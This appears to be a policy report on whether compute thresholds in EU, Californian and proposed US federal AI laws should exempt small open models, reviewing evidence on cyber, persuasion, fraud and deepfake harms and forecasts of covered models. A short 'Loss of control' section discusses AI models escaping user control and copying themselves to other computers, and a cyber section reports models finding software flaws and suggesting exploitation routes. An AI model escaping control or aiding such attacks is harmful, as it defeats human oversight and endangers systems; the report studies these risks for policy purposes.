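In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model available only to selected organisations, and reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist of AISLE, tested whether cheaper models could recognise some of the same flaws. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, a conclusion that suits AISLE's business of selling AI security tools.

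Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests in which the models had a great deal of help. Researchers isolated the faulty piece of code, explained where its input came from and often hinted at what to look for. The models only had to answer questions, without tools or a codebase to search. All eight models tested found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The table shows how five of the open models did on that flaw, on a corrected version of the same code and on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

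| Model | Parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the corrected code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion, 3.6 billion active | Yes | 0 of 3 runs | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion, 5.1 billion active | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | Yes | 0 of 3 | B- |

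gpt-oss-20b described the real flaw correctly, but it also reported a flaw every time it saw the corrected code. A person using it to search for unknown flaws would have to check many false alarms. It did better on a short, well-known exercise, where it correctly identified harmless code that many larger closed models misclassified as dangerous. Fort concludes that cyber ability is "jagged", meaning that a model's size does not reliably predict how it will do on a particular task.

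Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Fort asked the models how to overcome a practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. None proposed the method that Mythos had used, but several suggested others, which Fort did not test.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder version of the test, in which the company gave three leading closed models and two open ones the whole file instead of the relevant piece. None of them correctly found either flaw. They came closer when Semgrep narrowed the search to the right function, but they found the flaws consistently only after it gave them a precise description of how each one worked. Semgrep concluded that conventional software should pick out suspicious code first, a conclusion that favors the code-scanning software it sells.

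The two companies disagree more about what the results mean than about the results themselves. Open models can often explain a flaw once someone has shown them where to look, which could save time for an attacker with some skill. Neither company showed that a small model lets a novice find and exploit unknown flaws. But the leading closed models also failed Semgrep's test on whole files, so that test is not evidence that small models lag far behind the models most people can use.

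### Loss of control

Little direct evidence exists on whether a small model could escape its user's control. OpenAI tracks a related danger, a model's ability to improve AI systems, including itself. Wallace and colleagues left this ability out of their study because gpt-oss was "not close to" the High level and they thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. They gave no supporting test results.

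Frontier models are improving at skills relevant to these harms. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time in 2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023. AISI also found rapid gains in the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers.

Small models have one advantage in escaping control, because a copy needs only a modest computer to run on. But escaping would also require a model to make a long plan and recover from mistakes, and gpt-oss-120b failed on the simulated networks largely because it was weak at this. The protection this weakness provides will shrink as small models improve at long tasks. For now, neither the compute thresholds nor the published tests give much reason to think that a small model could cause a catastrophe by escaping control.

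### Persuasion, fraud and fake images

Small models need much less skill to deceive people than to break into a network. *Small models, big threats*, by Puri (2026) of the American research organisation RAND, makes the fullest case that the thresholds miss harms from deception. It defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

Puri first measured how quickly models with similar benchmark scores have become smaller. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, Puri took all the models that had reached a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. For a score of 35%, this size fell roughly tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on each benchmark.

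Training compute has fallen less than model size has, because developers now train small models on much more text. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and that a high score doesn't make a model useful. The tenfold figure applies to a modest score, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%.

#### Simulated campaigns

Puri next estimated how much computing power a person would need to run a harmful campaign with models this small. The simulated campaigns covered disinformation, targeted phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Puri based each one on a historical case to keep the simulations to a realistic size. These cases included an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars and the automated accounts that posted during the Brexit campaign. The Brexit case involved roughly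 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the work of generating each kind on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. Many details were uncertain, such as the length of a post or the resolution of an image, so the simulation repeated the calculation with different values.

Most of the resulting estimates were within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a chip in desktop computers that anyone can buy. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computation than the upper estimate for every campaign. These figures measure the computation needed to use a model, which training-compute thresholds do not count.

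Puri found that the campaigns also needed less computing power than ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation systems. With the computing power used for a single academic experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate research and business.

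The simulation shows that a person could afford to generate the material, but not that the material would deceive anyone. Puri concedes that it is "not totally proven" that models this small are good enough to run the campaigns, but expects that they soon will be if they are not already.

Experiments with people support part of that expectation. Puri cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found in 2025 that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. In other experiments, people identified fake faces and voices from very small generators only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Puri's evidence on phishing is less direct. Researchers found that emails written by Claude 3.5, a closed model, were as persuasive as those from human experts. Puri argues that small open models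 have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in user ratings, but higher ratings don't show that they write better phishing emails.

#### Harm that has already happened

The clearest case of real harm from a small model is DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It used a variant of pix2pix, an image model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. According to Puri, copies of the app still exist and contribute to sexual extortion. DeepNude shows that a model can cause serious harm without broad abilities or much training compute.

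Puri also gives figures for crimes that AI may have made easier. The FBI reported $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, and the security company SlashNext counted a 1,265% rise in phishing in the year after October 2022. Neither figure shows how much of the harm came from AI, let alone from small models, because investigators seldom disclose which model, if any, a criminal used.

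### How these harms fit the legal definitions

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk only for frontier models, so the table applies the definition as if it covered every model. It shows whether each of the main cases would meet the law's test of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also gives the nearest of the EU's four risks for each case.

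| Case | Type of evidence | Would it meet SB 53's definition? | Nearest EU risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude and its copies | Real harm | No, because the harm falls on one victim at a time | None of the four |
| Business email scams | Real harm, but the models are unknown | No, because the total comes from many separate incidents | Harmful manipulation, arguably |
| Brexit-style disinformation | Simulation of the computing power needed | No, because it causes no direct deaths or property loss | Harmful manipulation |
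| Kimi K3's attack on a simulated network | Test without defenders | The conduct would qualify, but probably not the scale | Cyber offence |
| gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological threats | Test of written knowledge | Only if the answers amounted to expert-level help | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

A small model that ran scams by itself could meet part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers extortion and theft, including "theft by false pretense", if a model commits them with no meaningful human oversight. But the victims would have to lose more than $1 billion in a single incident, and a law could reasonably treat thousands of small scams as one incident or as many separate ones.

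The state laws therefore don't cover most of the harm Puri describes, because of its type and scale as well as the size of the model. Lowering the compute threshold would still leave most of it uncovered. Other laws already cover some of it, including fraud laws and the EU's new ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. DeepNude is better evidence for laws like these than for extending SB 53.

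The EU's definition is broader because it includes manipulation and does not require a set number of deaths or amount of damage. But it is tied to the most advanced models, so a 7-billion-parameter model that persuades people as well as a much larger one would be difficult to fit into it, even though it could cause the same harm.

There is no public case of a smaller model materially helping with a weapon or a major attack, which would be the strongest reason to extend the catastrophe laws to such models. The director of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared from AI and biological weapons had not yet occurred, EconoTimes reported. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* likewise treats the first large terrorist attack with AI help as a future event. Cyber threats are becoming real faster than the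 other threats, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, because models can work directly on code and networks.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred with open models than with closed ones. Anthropic reported five instances between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, though it did not claim that they meant harm. Anthropic could find these instances because it monitors the servers Claude runs on. If someone had asked the same questions of a small open model running on a laptop, neither its developer nor the police would have had any record of it.

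## Who can change the thresholds, and which way have they moved?

The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, New York and Illinois, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. As far as the public record shows, no legislature or regulator in the EU or the United States has lowered a general compute threshold since the first one appeared in 2023. Most proposals for change would raise the thresholds or otherwise narrow the laws, which would leave small models even further outside them.

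### Two opposite pressures

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. A regulator with limited staff will eventually have more models than it can examine and will want to raise the threshold. But the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, which is a reason to lower it.

A legislature has to decide what a compute threshold is for before it can tell which way to move it. Suppose it set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023. If it wanted to cover only models close to the frontier, the threshold would have to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year. Three and a half years later, the threshold would be 4^3.5 = 128 times higher, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the legislature instead wanted to cover models at a fixed level of ability, and the compute needed to reach that level halves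 every eight months, the threshold would have to fall to about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of about 5,000.

Erben and colleagues put this choice to European regulators in their 2025 study. They also described a second reason for raising a threshold. Society may adapt to an ability, for example by using other AI models to defend against it, so that a model that was once risky no longer is.

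### How many models will cross the lines?

The most detailed forecast is by Kumar and Manning, who estimated in April 2025 that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 of these would exceed 10^26. The table gives their median for each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
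| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning started from the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average of a published forecast of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3 for training, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

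Of these quantities, the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest single run has a particularly strong effect. If that share is half, at most two developers can train a model that large, while up to 20 can if it is 5%. Kumar and Manning allowed for any share between 5% and 50%.

The forecast has been consistent with the data so far, but the data end around mid-2025. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by then, and the forecast implied about 34, halfway between its medians for the ends of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimates also put Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP. A count of three would be at the bottom of the forecast range for 2025.

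Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which were within the 90% range. This is a weak test, because they built the model with data from the same years. Their source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, omits many lesser-known ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But the number of models subject to the AI Act could be smaller, because not every model is on sale in Europe or counts as general-purpose.

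A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a forecast based on investment in the largest training run. Its median is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The estimates range from about 10 models if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

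Regulators worry about capacity because of numbers like these. If 77 models were above the European threshold at the end of 2026, as forecast, there would be about two for each of the 36 people Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

A threshold tied to the largest training run would avoid this growth. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would add only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The threshold would also rise every time someone trained a larger model, so small models would fall further below it each year.

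### The Commission's power to amend 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission would do this with a delegated act, which lets it change limited parts of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, it must first consult experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. A delegated act adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

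The Commission can raise or lower the threshold. Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that might justify a change. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, because more developers can then afford a run of 10^25 FLOP. The article's reference to the state of the art also favours raising it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

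The 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, which matters more for most small open models, is easier to change. It appears only in the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission can change it by issuing new guidelines.

### The dispute over raising the European threshold

France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, and the omnibus of July 2026 did not change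 the threshold.

Epoch AI's list suggests why France in particular might want a higher threshold. The only models on it from a company in the EU are Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP), both made by the French company Mistral AI. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free both from the presumption, along with most of their competitors, since 23 of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate are below 10^26.

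Erben and colleagues recommended that increase. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should focus on a number of models small enough to evaluate properly. They are outside experts, and neither the Joint Research Centre nor the Commission has endorsed their recommendation.

Erben and colleagues also proposed that regulators review the threshold twice a year. At the current growth in training compute, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for roughly a doubling. They considered an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers would find such a rule hard to plan around, and a leading company could influence the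 threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues preferred continuous assessment by a dedicated body.

They wanted regulators to lower the threshold only as a last resort, even though they accepted that abilities spread to models trained with less compute. A lower threshold would cover many outdated models unless the law also excluded those developed before a certain date. They noted that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

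That advice depends on the Commission being ready to use its power to designate models. In February 2026, the Commission put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among its lower priorities for the year, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). LexisNexis' summary of that report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the higher priorities. It was unclear whether the lower-priority items would have to wait until after 2026. This order is a problem if some small models are dangerous, because a review could raise the threshold before the Commission had clarified how it would deal with models below it.

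The review had produced no commitment by April, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The member states' representatives on the AI Board met again on 18 November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists subjects the meeting covered, including recent technological developments, regulatory sandboxes and market surveillance, but mentions no change to the threshold, which is still 10^25 in early December 2026. The Board will next meet in March 2027.

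Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not change what developers must do for small models, since none is above 10^25. But a company that trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and currently has to assess the model's systemic risks, would no longer have to unless the Commission designated the model. Small models distilled from it might then inherit abilities that nobody had been required to test for.

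Some campaigners are more concerned with how the Commission applies the current threshold. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the amount of compute used.

### California's yearly recommendations

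SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how the Legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and no public draft is known as of early December 2026.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed this power before passing the bill and gave the Department of Technology an advisory role instead. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency revise the compute thresholds every year. Under SB 53, a change needs a new statute, and a California law passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028.

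The Department also has limited room to recommend covering small models. SB 53 requires it to aim for a definition that applies to foundation models "at the frontier" of AI development. An 8-billion-parameter model that matches the frontier of two years ago is not at the frontier now. The Department could follow that instruction and recommend a threshold higher than 10^26. This fits poorly with the Legislature's finding about the future risks of models behind the frontier.

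SB 53 also requires the Department to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour keeping a simple compute threshold. The Department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, so a federal statute could influence California's threshold even if it left state law in force.

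New York's new office can write rules only for frontier models, and the Illinois law doesn't explicitly empower any agency to make rules, as Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something*.

### The two federal texts of 2026

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Obernolte followed it in July with a narrower text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold, but they differ on which developers they cover and who could change the threshold.

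| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun a frontier model, with more than $50 million in yearly revenue | Has trained or begun a frontier model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development |
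| Very large frontier developer | No such category | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending |
| Who could change the compute threshold | Congress | Congress; a Commerce Department official could only raise it |
| Review | Yearly recommendations to Congress from 1 January 2028 | At least every two years |

#### The June draft

The draft would exempt some developers that the state laws cover, because it sets a minimum revenue even for ordinary frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the draft.

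Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend updates to the definitions each year, which could widen or narrow them. The director would also report gaps in the Center's legal powers, and these reports would be a natural place to raise the risks of small models. But these duties would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, so Congress would receive only two or three reports. The Commerce Department would have broad power to write regulations, but the compute threshold is not among the subjects listed.

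For small models, the draft's limits on state law might matter more than its threshold. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted by Bullock. This ban would cover models of every size, while the federal safety duties would apply only above 10^26 operations. A state that wanted to require developers of small biological models to test them before release would probably have to wait until the ban ended, even though no federal duty would replace its law. States could still enforce general laws and rules on what happens after deployment.

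Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, because federal agencies have far more capacity than the states to write and enforce technical rules. But he opposes it as written because he thinks it would override too many state laws.

#### The July text and its one-way power

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

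When using this power, the Under Secretary would have to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. The official would also have to consider advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs, inflation and the effect on the companies covered. Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason a threshold might need to fall, but the official could not lower one. If the official concluded that dangerous models were now below the threshold, the only options would be to leave it where it was or ask Congress to change the law.

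Suppose the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months after the bill takes effect. An ability that needs 10^26 operations at the start would need:

10^26 ÷ 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 after two years

10^26 ÷ 2^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 after four years

After two years, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 69 trillion training tokens to reach that ability, more than developers of small models are known to use. After four years, it would need fewer than 9 trillion, an ordinary amount today. By the second review, a small model might be as capable as a model that the law covered when it took effect, and the Under Secretary could not extend the law to it. The rate may well change, but any steady improvement eventually leads to the same problem.

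A mistaken increase would also be hard to reverse. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later found that models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations were dangerous, a developer could argue that repealing the increase amounted to lowering the threshold. The text does not address this. It does delay every increase by at least 180 days and requires the Under Secretary to publish the reasons for each decision on whether to raise the threshold.

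The July text is stricter than the state laws in one respect, because its test for a large developer includes spending. It would cover a company with $60 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in development costs, whereas the states' $500 million revenue test would put that company in the lighter tier. The July text would therefore cover well-funded start-ups, but not developers that make only small models.

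#### Prospects after the November elections

Neither text had become law by early December 2026. Bullock wrote in July that the June draft probably faced opposition in both parties and that neither sponsor appeared to have their party leaders' support. The July text names only Obernolte as its sponsor, although Trahan's office published it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk mentions. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Someone would have to reintroduce either text in a House that Obernolte's party no longer controls, so a new version could well have a different rule on thresholds. President Trump could also veto it.

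### Has any general threshold ever fallen?

None of the general compute thresholds in these laws has fallen. Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for biological models from the start, but no later law copied it.

Lawmakers have twice written and then removed clauses that would have covered some models below 10^26 operations: SB 1047's performance test and the RAISE Act's distillation clause. The main change that widened coverage, New York's removal of its cost test, affected only models above 10^26 operations.

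Part of the explanation is that a threshold low enough to cover dangerous small models would also cover many others. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25. A regulator that lowered the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23 to reach a few dangerous small models would have had to supervise all the others too. The companies facing new duties would also have had a strong reason to oppose the change, while people who might be harmed by a future small model are harder to organise.

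## Should small models stay exempt, and what could replace a compute threshold?

Most small models should probably stay exempt from the duties that apply to frontier models. Complying with those duties could cost more than training a small model, and there is no public case of a small model causing a catastrophe. But the exemption is safe only if someone checks what small open models can do as they catch up with older large ones, and no American or European law requires anyone to check. Some alternatives to a compute threshold would miss the same small models, and others would cover many harmless ones.

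To compare the options, suppose that the developer of the distilled 8-billion-parameter model from the section on the state laws publishes its weights. Training the model took 4.8 × 10^22 operations, or about $67,000 of chip time at $2 an hour. Training the frontier model it was distilled from took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and generating the training text took another 10^24.

### The case for the exemption

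Many of the costs of complying with a safety law are no lower for smaller models. Suppose a law required tests for dangerous capabilities and an outside audit, which together cost $200,000 per model. That is about 0.1% of the frontier model's $167 million chip-time cost, but three times the cost of training the small one. A student who fine-tuned the small model over a weekend might face the same bill. Compute thresholds spare small developers this burden, and Caputo adds that they spare users too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends that rules on computing apply only to specialised AI chips and target the largest risks, so that they affect individuals as little as possible.

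Open models also support research and competition. Scientists need a model's parameters to study how it works inside or how easily someone can remove its safeguards. A letter of 24 July 2026 urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely, on the grounds that they widen access and give users more control. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft, which hosts the letter, has a commercial interest because it sells cloud computing that many customers use to run such models.

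New duties might also push users towards models that no American or European regulator can reach. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), which proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, agrees that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and wants the US government to make safer American ones a national priority. If new duties led a start-up to build on a Chinese model instead of an American one, an American developer would lose a customer and the start-up's product would be no safer.

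In the United States, requiring approval before publishing a model would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway.

### Early warning from larger models

Another argument for the exemption is that new dangers appear first in the largest models. Pilz, Heim and Brown set out the reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability, which they call the access effect. But the richest developers use the same improvements to build more capable models, which is the performance effect. The leaders therefore stay ahead, so a government that watches them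 learns about a dangerous ability before it spreads.

How much time this gives depends on how smaller developers catch up. Suppose a developer has a hundredth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If efficiency were the only way to catch up, the developer would need:

log2(100) × 8 months ≈ 53 months

Yet models that fit on a gaming chip trailed the frontier by only 6 to 12 months in 2025. That is much less warning of what small models will be able to do than efficiency gains alone would suggest, partly because small models can be distilled from larger ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown are probably still right that frontier models gain new general abilities first, since a larger model has to exist before a smaller one can be distilled from it.

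A warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. Warnings help most in cybersecurity, because software companies can fix a flaw before attackers find it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June a presidential order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their systems and setting up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which implies that a large open model would match Mythos's April abilities between August and November. The real interval may be longer, since Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models at turning known flaws into working attacks. Warnings are less useful against biological threats, because nobody can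 develop a vaccine or screen every supplier of genetic material in a few months.

The state laws make poor use of the warning time. California lets a large frontier developer wait three months between summaries of risks from internal use, which is half of a six-month warning. None of the three laws requires an agency to check whether small open models now pose a danger found earlier in a large one.

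Acting late is also worse with open models. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models at all. Once the first open model with a dangerous ability is out, governments can do little except defend against it. Pilz, Heim and Brown similarly wanted governments to prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available, by building defences or slowing the spread of the worst ones. Their argument supports exempting small models only if governments make those preparations.

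### The argument from marginal risk

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, gave a different reason for not restricting open models. In July 2024 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that Executive Order 14110 had called for. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing the weights adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

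By this test, the 8-billion-parameter model adds little risk. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already download Kimi K3, which is far more capable. The small model differs mainly in that it runs on a laptop, where no cloud company can see what its user asks. Regulators who judge models by marginal risk therefore have a reason to concentrate on the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, which will usually be a large one. Specialised models are an exception, because a small model trained on biological data could be the first of any size to reach such an ability.

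The test's weakness is that the baseline rises with every release, as Wallace and colleagues warned. In its report, the NTIA advised continuing to collect evidence to guard against this, but six months later the Trump administration revoked the order that had called for the report.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, then an AI researcher at Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and argued that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Developers were getting more capability from smaller models, and techniques applied after training could make a model more dangerous without adding to its training compute. Hooker recommended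 thresholds that change over time and measures that combine compute with other indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this but reply that Hooker misunderstood the purpose of thresholds. They say tests of a model's abilities track risk better but are costly and come late, so they defend compute only as a first filter. They add that training methods improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

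The reply works better for large closed models than for small open ones. A regulator needs an early measure mainly because a developer should protect a dangerous model from theft during training, and theft matters much less if the developer plans to give the model away. The important decision for an open model is whether to publish it, and tests done before release can inform that decision. The objection about cost still applies, since a small developer may be unable to afford good tests. The reply also depends on the disputed assumption that a model below the filter needs no examination.

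### Seven rules applied to one model

The table applies seven possible rules to the 8-billion-parameter model. The row for the moving threshold uses Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models such a rule would add each year.

| Rule | Would it cover the model? | Who else would it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^24 | Only if the law counts the compute used to write the training text | Any 30-billion-parameter model trained on more than 5.6 trillion tokens |
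| Threshold of 4 × 10^22 | Yes | At least 324 models by May 2025, and probably many more |
| Threshold of 10^26 that includes the teacher's compute | Yes, at about 1.2 × 10^26 | Every other student of the same teacher |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest training run | No | 14 to 16 new large models a year |
| Capability trigger | Only if it did well enough in the tests | Any model that passed the same mark |
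| Rule for companies that spend heavily on AI | Only if such a company made it | Every model from a few companies |
| Rule on use | The rule would apply to its users, not its developer | Users of any model |

#### A lower threshold

A law that covered the model based on its own training compute would need a threshold less than 1/2,000 of the American one. Such a law would also apply to anyone with about $60,000 to spend on training, including many university groups, and to old models that nobody worries about.

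Developers could probably handle light duties, such as registering the model and publishing a page on its abilities, but the regulator would still have to read the filings. Imposing the full duties for frontier models at this level would end much academic work on language models or move it to countries without such a law.

The threshold would also quickly become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a developer could match the model two years later with 6 × 10^21 operations, well below the new threshold. A narrower version would follow Executive Order 14110 and lower the threshold only for models trained mainly on biological data. It would affect few developers, but it would miss this model, which was trained on general text.

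#### Counting the teacher's compute

Adding the teacher's compute would bring the model above 10^26 operations and put almost no extra burden on developers who train without a teacher. This rule comes closest to measuring where the model's abilities came from, but it would be hard to apply.

A developer who bought the training text from another company would seldom know how much compute the teacher had used. The rule would also have to deal with chains of models. If the teacher's compute passed from student to student without limit, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model on a few hundred chatbot answers could become responsible for a frontier model. If the rule counted only one generation back, a company could train an intermediate model and distil from that. The combined compute total also would not distinguish a student trained to answer customers' questions from one trained to find software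 flaws.

A rule that covered only developers distilling their own frontier models would largely avoid these problems. Those developers know how much compute the teacher model used and already employ people who can test the student model. New York's deleted clause covered models distilled from any developer's frontier model, but not student models this cheap to train.

#### A threshold that moves

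A threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run would now be about a thousand times the compute used to train the small model, and the gap would keep growing. Such a rule keeps the regulator's work manageable by exempting small models altogether.

A threshold could instead fall over time to stay at a fixed level of ability, as SB 1047's performance clause would have done. A threshold that started at 10^25 in mid-2023 and halved every eight months would reach this model in the second half of 2028. By then it would also cover most other language models trained from scratch.

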